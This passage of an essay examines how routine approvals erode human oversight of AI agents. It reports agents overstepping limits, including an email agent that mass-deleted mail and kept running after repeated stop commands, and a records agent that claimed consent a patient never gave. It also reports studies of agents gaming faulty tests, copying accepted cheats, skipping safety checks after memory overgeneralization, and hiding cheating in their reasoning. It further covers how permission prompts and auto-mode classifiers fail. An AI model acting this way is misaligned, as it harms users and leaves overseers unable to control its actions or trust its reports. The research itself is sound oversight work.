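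The researchers found a similar effect outside the laboratory rover setting. *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (ASIS, 2011) reports that people who had escaped damage by chance acted as if a similar situation were less risky. But the effect depends on how people interpret the event. They underestimate the danger when they think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015).

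For an operator, the hard part is recognizing that there was a near miss in the first place. Everyone in these experiments was told about the luck or could work it out. The supervisor could find the two customers named Nguyen only by asking how the agent decides that tickets match. Checking more of its results would reveal nothing until one was wrong.

### What 400 clean merges show

Suppose the agent's method is sound and the company wants to know how reliable it is. The agent has merged 400 pairs of tickets, and someone has checked them all and found no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because an agent that makes rare mistakes will often get through 400 cases without one.

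If each merge has the same probability p of being wrong, and the merges are independent of one another, then the chance of n correct merges in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 400 clean merges, the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is no higher than about 3/400, or 0.75%, but a rate just below that would mean about 37 bad merges in the next 5,000.

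| Checked cases, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors that rate would produce in 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | about 2,250 |
| 40 | 7.2% | about 360 |
| 400 | 0.75% | about 37 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | less than 1 |

The top row roughly matches the supervisor's check of the credits. If "a few" means five, that check could rule out an agent that gets most credits wrong but not one that gets four in ten wrong. At the other end, ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, which would take more than four years at 20 merges a day.

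The true rate is probably well below these upper bounds. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes at the start that every error rate is equally likely, the best estimate after 400 clean merges is 1 in 402, or about 12 bad merges in 5,000. An operator who already knows that similar software rarely makes this mistake could reasonably estimate an even lower rate, but that confidence would come mostly from this prior knowledge and only a little from the 400 merges.

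The calculation is also valid only if someone would have noticed every error. If the supervisor read only 40 of the 400 merged tickets, the row for 40 applies. The absence of complaints is even weaker evidence, because a customer whose second question disappeared in a merge may assume that the company ignored it.

Errors also accumulate when an agent performs several steps in a row. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat says that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the steps are independent, all 20 succeed only about 36% of the time. Even with an error rate of 0.75% per step, about one 20-step run in seven would contain a mistake. A good record on merging tickets therefore doesn't show that an agent will be reliable when it merges tickets, closes them and pays out credits in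 a single run.

The biggest assumption is that p stays the same, which requires future cases to resemble past ones. Suppose the company raises its prices and hundreds of customers write in the same week about the same new amount. The agent would then be matching tickets in a situation that was almost absent from the first 400, so the 0.75% would no longer apply. More clean merges from before the price rise wouldn't have helped, just as more shuttle flights in mild weather wouldn't have shown how the O-rings behaved in the cold.

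### Summer Yue's inbox

This assumption failed in February 2026 for Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta. She had been using OpenClaw to help manage her email. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, which, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, had gained her trust. She then used it on her real inbox. As in the example of Emily, she asked it only to suggest what to archive or delete, and she added "don't action until I tell you to".

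The agent began deleting email in bulk. Willison describes the user's posts and a screenshot of the conversation. The screenshot shows that she asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, then told the agent not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again in capitals at 6:03. It kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Goldman reports that it deleted the entire inbox, but The Daily Star reports that it trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

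Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was too big. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session outgrows that limit, the harness replaces older material with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Her small test inbox never triggered compaction, but the real one did, and the agent lost her instruction to wait in the process.

Compaction explains how the agent could forget that it had to ask, but not why it then deleted things. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the director's reply to someone who suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She wrote that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand but might have missed something.

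If her account is right, she could not have found the problem by extending her weeks of testing, because the failure needed a condition that the test inbox never produced. A year of clean runs would have greatly lowered the rule-of-three bound, but only for small inboxes. She would probably have learned more from a single trial on a copy of the large inbox.

Yue had relied on good results to move the agent into a new setting. This wasn't after-the-fact approval, since she never accepted any unrequested deletions. She called her decision a "rookie mistake", which seems a little harsh. The two inboxes obviously differed in size, but seeing why that would matter required knowing how the harness handles long sessions. Operators of commercial agents often know less about their harness than she did.

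### Where a track record is enough

Operators should take results into account, because a company that has checked 400 merges knows much more than it did in the first week. How much it can rely on that record depends mainly on whether people can undo the action, how often it happens, whether its errors come to light, and whether the circumstances stay the same.

Merging does well on most of these. If the ticket system keeps both originals, an employee can separate them again, so 37 bad merges in 5,000 might be acceptable. Merging tickets from two different customers is riskier, because one might then receive the other's billing details, and separating the tickets wouldn't undo that. The head of support could avoid this by approving merges only for tickets from the same customer account. A record with no errors wouldn't show the need for this limit, which comes from thinking about what could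 go wrong.

Closing tickets is harder to judge from past results. It happens often and is easy to undo, because the customer can write again, but many errors would go unnoticed because a customer whose problem wasn't solved might just give up. To learn the real error rate, the company would have to ask some of the customers whose tickets were closed.

Stability is the condition operators are most likely to overlook, because circumstances can change without anyone at the company doing anything. A new version of the model, a different ticket system or a busy season can make an old record less relevant. It would help to write down the circumstances in which the agent built up its record, and to restart the count when one of them changes. The behavior can stay on after a restart, but operators would need to check more cases for a while.

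In February 2026, Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, made a similar point to Goldman when he said that agents are fine for simple, low-stakes work "with high tolerance for error". Agents have improved considerably since then. A more capable agent will make fewer mistakes, so it can be trusted with more, but its error rate is harder to measure because someone has to check more cases when errors are rare.

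The case for accepting the behavior is weakest for small credits, because the company can't easily take money back from a customer and the supervisor had only a handful of checked cases to go on. The company could have built up a record without that risk if the agent had kept drafting credits for approval, as its instructions required. Each draft that a person corrected would have been an error caught before any money was paid. After a few hundred drafts, the head of support could have decided whether to let the agent pay small amounts itself, provided that the person approving the drafts had actually been reading them.

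## How closely people examine routine approvals

The fourth premise of the erosion argument is that when people approve things often, they examine each one only lightly, as the supervisor did with the credits. The best data on this come from permission prompts in coding agents. People answer these prompts just before an action, whereas the supervisor judged the credits afterwards.

### Approving before and after an action

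A person answering a permission prompt can prevent the action by refusing, but has to decide without knowing how it will turn out. By the time someone reads about the action in a log, they know at least part of the result, but objecting can change only what the agent does next.

Later review has some advantages, since the agent isn't waiting and the reviewer can inspect a finished result. But a reviewer can leave a log unopened, while answering a prompt takes at least a click. Outcome bias may also keep a reviewer who sees a correct credit from asking whether the agent should have paid it.

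In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how closely they checked their agents' code and the actions they approved. Of these, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of those 105 often approved at least one type of agent action, such as reading sensitive files, without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

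Someone who clicks through prompts may therefore still read the finished code with care, and the prompt data would understate that care. But the code doesn't show everything the agent did. A command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in it, and only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. The supervisor's task was closer to auditing actions than to reviewing code. The developers' answers are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless and duplicate ones.

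*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-generated pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) receive no review at all. When people did review AI-generated code, they went through 11.8% more rounds than with human-written code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of the agent changes that projects accepted needed a verified fix within 30 days. These changes looked much like the rest when they were accepted, so reviewers had little sign of which ones would need fixing.

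The prompt data apply best where reviewing a log resembles answering prompts. A log of merged tickets, like a long series of prompts, contains many similar items that are nearly always fine, so reviewers' attention probably fades in much the same way. The data can't show how often nobody opens the log.

### Permission prompts and proposed plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It suggested that many users approve them by reflex, but acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

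A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. If only 10 prompts in 1,000 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the prompts, and someone who read none of them would approve 100%. To tell the two reviewers apart, one has to know how they handled the 10 prompts that deserved a refusal.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they do object when they see a reason to. Attention doesn't explain the whole gap between 3% and 39%, because a plan contains many choices and users may reject one just to get a better version. A plan also describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, while a permission prompt often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 reports about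 agents and files that the paper analyzed, 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, and 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

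Most people seem to focus on requests that look risky. In the same survey, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it leaves the least for small extras that look helpful, and the support agent's new habits began with extras like these.

Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure, and that tools shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. This weakens the rival view, which relies on repeated approvals as evidence. The supervisor thought about the first merge, so that approval is evidence of what the company wants, but the fortieth adds very little if the supervisor barely looked at the merge.

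### Allow-rules that stop the questions

Many Claude Code users have arranged for the agent to stop asking. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. Nearly all of these users had a very broad one:

- 5% of users allowed every shell command.
- Another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which covers any command that starts with "python". A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so Anthropic considers these rules practically equivalent to allowing everything.

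The share of users with an allow-rule was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that pace, every user would have had one within a year, so the growth had to slow eventually. A wider count, which included people who had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or had used the mode that skips permission checks, came to 62% of users. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

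An allow-rule removes the examination, so it goes further than a hasty approval. Setting one can still be a considered choice, as it was for the developer who was tired of being asked about cloud logs. But it seems unlikely that 43% of users had thought through everything a Python program can do. Anthropic's engineers say that many people set such rules for convenience. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) states that always-allow choices reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface".

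Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, suspends these broad rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. When a user goes back to manual approval after several months, the agent may therefore ask for approval of very little.

### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic tested whether people notice a permission prompt they should refuse, because the approval rate alone can't show this. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the prompt.

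The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Another 110 got past both. Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

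The design limits what these figures show:

- The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. They did know that they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.
- Each tester saw only one planted command. The drop from 17% to 5% therefore compares different people, and it measures fatigue only if those who saw the command late were otherwise similar to those who saw it early.
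- Anthropic was studying its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The commands were also of the kind its classifier is built to stop.

Willison responded the next day that he "absolutely" accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the planted commands. He was more worried about prompt injection. Anthropic reported that none of 720 attack attempts had succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He gave the example of a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package before testing. He didn't see how any version of auto mode could stop that, so he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

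People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In Yan's simulated workday, participants who had to approve every action refused about 60% of those that went beyond the task. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and should have refused 7. The professional testers were looking for one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones, a harder task and closer to real use.

In Yan's study, the agent offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for. Between 84% and 100% of participants approved, depending on the permission system, while no more than 74% approved any other out-of-scope action in any group. The call looked helpful and cost nothing, so many participants may have wanted it. Participants also reported feeling in control under all three permission systems, although one let through considerably more out-of-scope actions than the others.

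The support agent repeated the same unwanted action many times, which neither experiment tested. Repetition gives a reviewer more chances to catch the action, but those chances aren't independent, because a person who has approved something 19 times expects to see it again. If they were independent, a reviewer with a 13.6% chance of catching the action each time would catch it at least once in 20 reviews about 95% of the time (1 − 0.864²⁰). With a 5% chance each time, the figure would be 64%.

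### What the reviewer gets to see

Poor decisions are partly due to what the approval prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies violations that often can't be seen in the action under review. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Following instructions hidden in a vendor's note, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the request breaks the user's rule only because of how the agent made the file.

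They gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens, and each volunteer decided on six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
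| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. People did better with the last screen than with the log, but with 20 people per group the difference could be due to chance. Better decisions also took about twice as long as decisions made with the ordinary prompt, which would add up over hundreds of approvals.

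A similar screen might have helped the supervisor, who saw each credit as a separate small event. A page showing the wording of the refund instruction and a count of the 60 credits the agent had paid without a draft would have made the conflict obvious. The study tested approval before the action, but its best screens showed the original rule and the history, and a supervisor needs both just as much afterwards.

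### Whether supervision lapsed or changed form

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) interprets the decline in prompt-by-prompt approval more favorably. New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

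Anthropic suggests that new users check every step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, but with experience they come to let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. If that is right, the high approval rate for prompts is weak evidence of how well people supervise agents overall.

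The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some support for this, as 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. About half (51%) gave changes beyond the request as a reason for intervening, so at least some of this supervision concerns scope.

The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings steer new users toward approving each step. Interruptions are also counted per turn, and an agent that doesn't stop for approval can do more in a single turn. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions, interrupting 9% of turns would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than 5% did. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to oversight. In 17% of the cases Anthropic sampled, the agent was slow,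 stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Other evidence suggests that people don't fully make up for the approvals they skip. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review when asked, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched agents work and mostly relied on reviewing the output. These interviews may not represent current practice, because they took place in mid-2025, 12 of the developers worked for one company, and the group tended to assign small tasks that needed little watching.

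Anthropic's reading is plausible for a developer sitting in front of the screen. It fits the support agent less well, since that agent handles tickets all day and the supervisor sees the results later, if at all. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test the output before releasing it. An interruption also corrects only the current task. A developer who stops an agent from rewriting a neighboring file deals with that file but leaves the written instructions unchanged.

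### What an automated reviewer can decide

Automated reviewers don't get tired, and they are quickly becoming the norm. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal or VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

Anthropic designed the classifier to read the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them before blocking or allowing them.

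The classifier seems to prevent harm. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Also, a model graded the harm.

It is less reliable at judging consent. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behavior, it let 17% through. In most of those it identified the danger, but interpreted something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. Sometimes it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action, although, as Anthropic puts it, "one approval isn't a pattern". The supervisor made a similar mistake by treating an approved merge as a reason to accept closed tickets.

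*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested the automated reviewers in three products on out-of-scope but mostly undramatic actions, such as deleting a colleague's old files during a cleanup. The reviewers approved 54% of these actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. More capable models didn't consistently help, mainly because 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. A human or automated reviewer could have applied those rules only by already knowing what the user wanted.

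Once the researchers stated the rules, the reviewers approved only 8% to 26% of the same actions, and they also blocked fewer legitimate ones. Among the remaining errors, Codex's reviewer in one run approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it had rated as poorly authorized. It nearly always described the action as small, limited or reversible, which the supervisor could also have said of a four-dollar credit.

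An automated reviewer at the support company would probably have done better than the supervisor and caught the credits, since the instructions say that a person approves refunds. But the instructions don't mention merges, and each merge is harmless and helps to answer a billing question, so the reviewer would have allowed all 400. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, but actions it keeps allowing don't trigger that return.

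Someone at the company still has to decide whether merging belongs in the agent's job, which depends on what the company wants. Automated review can make that decision less likely, since it removes the prompts that might have alerted someone to the merging. The same software could help by counting recurring actions that the instructions don't mention and sending the head of support a short list each month. She would judge "the agent now merges duplicate tickets" once, instead of glancing at hundreds of separate merges. The 39% rejection rate for plans gives some reason to hope that people would read such a list carefully, though they may become less careful after several months.

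## How acceptance changes what agents do next

The last premise of the erosion argument is that agents treat acceptance as permission. If so, an agent thanked for merging duplicate tickets will keep merging them and will also try similar actions. Experiments support this premise for forbidden shortcuts, which many models copy once they see that a system has accepted one. Nobody seems to have run the same test on useful but unrequested work, such as merging tickets.

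### How an approval reaches the agent

An approval affects an agent only if some trace of it reaches the agent. If a supervisor looks at a merged ticket, likes it and closes the window, the agent doesn't change. An approval can make a difference in three ways.

An agent may read that its earlier behavior was accepted. A model responds to the text in its context, which can include its instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, its own saved notes and other agents' work. If a user thanks the agent in a chat, the message stays in context for the rest of the session, and the harness may carry it into later sessions through a memory file. An agent can also see acceptance when nobody commented, because an old ticket can show that somebody merged the change and nobody reverted it.

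A saved permission changes the harness. It removes the pause at which a person could refuse a command, but it doesn't make the model more inclined to run that command. Yan mentions a research system, Conleash, that reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments. With limits like these, approving a four-dollar credit wouldn't have to allow a forty-dollar one.

The model's developer may also train on work that people approved, which makes the model more likely to do similar work. Training changes the model itself, so it can affect customers who never approved anything.

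### Accepted cheats in a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how agents respond to text about acceptance. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, where an agent is one model session that submitted work. In experiments with several rounds, each agent counts once per round. Vaid recorded the design, sample size and predictions before each experiment.

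Each agent received a programming problem whose test file contained one wrong expected value, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to write ABORT and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. It cheated if it made the test pass, for example by returning the wrong value that the test expected.

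In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. The harness labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted the cheats and rejected the correct solutions.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The 94% and 4% figures seem to come from live teams, where an unusually tempting problem could have led to both the first cheat and the later ones. Vaid therefore also planted records and varied one feature at a time. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without the planted cheat and 86% with it, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate went up less, from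 17% to 58%.

The 44% is much higher than the 7% for lone agents, probably because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave single agents that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and the sentence was left out. A general remark about what gets accepted was therefore enough to produce cheating, even when agents had no earlier cheat to copy.

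### Taking an acceptance back

Vaid's experiments on labels are the most directly relevant to after-the-fact approval, because they keep the cheat the same and change how it is labeled in the record. All figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Change to a record with an accepted cheat | Cheated before the change | Cheated after it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
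| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Remove the sentence about how acceptance works | 96% | 81% |
| Add a note admitting that the test is faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Add an honest agent's note that it had aborted | 96% | 93% |

Two thirds of agents cheated even though the audit line also showed that the cheater had been penalized. The note about the faulty test worked better on other models, reducing GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 86% to 44%.

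Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 (34%) of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In the live teams, 33% had cheated in the first round without seeing any cheat, so it isn't clear how much the rejected example added. In the planted records, though, most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected".

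The copying probably has two causes. An accepted cheat may act as permission. Agents often gave that reason in their written reasoning, and one wrote that past records suggested the approach "was deemed acceptable". The record also supplies a method, because the cheat is the only passing code the agents can see. Showing single agents a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the cheat to an accepted teammate made no further difference. The label experiments suggest that permission adds to the effect of the example, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the example has a considerable effect by itself.

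To separate the two, Vaid also applied a probe to the internal activations of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The probe was trained to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. On its scale, 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed. An accepted cheat scored 0.49, and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. This fits the permission explanation, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

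A late correction has the same weakness if the support agent can read its old tickets. A supervisor can add "we shouldn't have allowed this" to the file, but the file will still contain 60 examples of how to pay a credit without a draft. It may help a little that the agent would be reading its own past work instead of a teammate's. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

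### New problems and warnings

Under the premise, agents also move on to neighboring actions, so the effect of acceptance must outlast the original task. Vaid gave agents a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record on the first. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

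In networks of 256 agents that started with one planted cheater and no labels, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem. By the fourth round after the cheat, 30% of agents were cheating. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but much less once the cheat was labeled "accepted" in the record. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when it was labeled "accepted". A second warning reduced cheating further. With one unlabeled cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated after no warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. The support company might likewise do better to raise doubts about a new habit before anyone approves it, although these warnings went to agents, not supervisors.

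### How much the model matters

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. It clearly understood the task, so a failure to see how the cheat worked doesn't explain its honesty. Agents evidently don't have to treat acceptance as permission, but Vaid tested no other Anthropic model.

How models rank in copying cheats from examples may change with the setup and with each release, so an operator shouldn't conclude that one company's models are immune. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to cheat and gave their passing code to other models as examples. One trick was a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it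 saw, while the newer Claude Opus 5 cheated in 15% to 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and received error messages, it cheated in up to 25% of those cases.

Models also differ outside programming. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol had twelve models choose a supplier under an environmental regulation that made compliant suppliers cost nearly twice as much. News that a similar agent's company had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two models. News that the company had been fined could increase compliance, which rose from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast when the expected fine was small.

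A manager's blanket authorization had a much stronger effect, reducing compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty. The manager had no power to waive a state regulation, just as the shift supervisor may have no power to waive the company's refund rule. An agent that can't tell who has authority may accept permission from the wrong person.

### Harmless approvals in an agent's memory

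Vaid and Hu studied cheating, so their results could be specific to rule-breaking. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) began with harmless interactions, which makes it the closest match to the support agent's case.

Researchers gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for its memory. The researchers then loaded that note into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, where the agent should have asked the user or run a check before acting.

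Without memory, agents skipped the check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it 66% to 81% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 35% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of task. The chores all involved code, but the effect was about as large in tasks from everyday life.

Liang and colleagues trace this to two kinds of overgeneralization. Let H be the original interaction and m the memory of it, and let sc(H) and sc(m) be the situations that each one covers. An agent overgeneralizes in writing when

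sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

which means that the note covers at least one situation that the interaction didn't. If the supervisor says "no need to ask me about merges" and the agent writes "no need to ask the supervisor", the note now covers credits too. An agent can also overgeneralize in reading, by acting on a careful note in a situation that the note doesn't cover.

A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes broader than the user's instruction. One note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". But agents that received the full transcript, which can't be broader than the conversation it records, also skipped the check in 10% to 60% of cases. The breadth of a note didn't reliably predict unsafe behavior either, so an operator who only looks for sweeping statements in an agent's memory file will miss some of the risk.

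Their experiment on tests connects harmless approvals with Vaid's cheating, because approved, useful work led one model to do something forbidden that looked similar. Agents first made a series of repairs in which the test really was out of date and updating it was correct. Notes from ten such sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on problems with faulty tests from 29% to 74%, but barely affected Claude Fable 5.

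Notes had large effects here but very little in Vaid's experiment, which is a little surprising. The content of the notes may explain the difference. Liang and colleagues' agents recorded a user's explicit wish or a procedure they had repeated ten times, while Vaid's agents had seen someone else's cheat on a single problem and may not have written down any rule that a successor could apply.

Memory can make agents more likely to act even when nobody has waived a check. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let agents store lessons from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful requests. On one set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing the lessons with other text of the same length brought the rates back to 38% and 17%, so the longer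 prompt wasn't the cause. The lessons described how to finish tasks but rarely when to stop. Adding examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

An agent may also stretch a permission even when it still has the exact wording. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle patients' paperwork, an agent asked a patient whether it could sign a consent form for his primary care office, and he agreed. The agent later relied on that permission when it told a wheelchair clinic that the patient had signed a consent for its evaluation, which he had not agreed to.

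None of these experiments tests an agent that did something extra and was thanked for it. In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, the user explicitly waived a safeguard, which is a stronger signal than letting a credit stand. Their results still make it plausible that a narrow approval becomes a broad habit if the agent has a memory and the approval is stored in it.

### Training on approved work

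Some developers quickly turn users' reactions into training data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model to earn more of them, and tests the result before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with the earlier version, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

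If users' reactions count as rewards, a useful extra that people leave in place could become more common without anyone deciding it should. Cursor's examples of unplanned learning were less useful. At one point the training discarded examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to produce a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

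More worryingly, when training rewards one narrow kind of forbidden behavior, a model can learn other bad behaviors too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an example from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Models that learned to game coding tests went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, although nobody had trained them to do either.

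The same work found that when the training prompt described gaming the tests as acceptable, the models still gamed them but mostly didn't become misaligned in other ways. This technique is called inoculation prompting, which Anthropic describes as explicitly requesting an undesired behavior during training and dropping the request when the model is in use. It probably works because the model is rewarded for something the prompt allowed, so the reward doesn't teach it to break rules.

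Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat without the permissive prompt became more misaligned, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers then tried giving permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, but after the same coding training it was more misaligned than the models given no permission.

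Forbidding the behavior isn't enough to stop it if training keeps rewarding it. Hu and colleagues found that prohibitions in the training prompt delayed and reduced cheating but didn't prevent it, and that models often hid or disguised the cheating in their reasoning. One model still recognized the tricks as cheating but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

The case for permissive prompts has some weak points:

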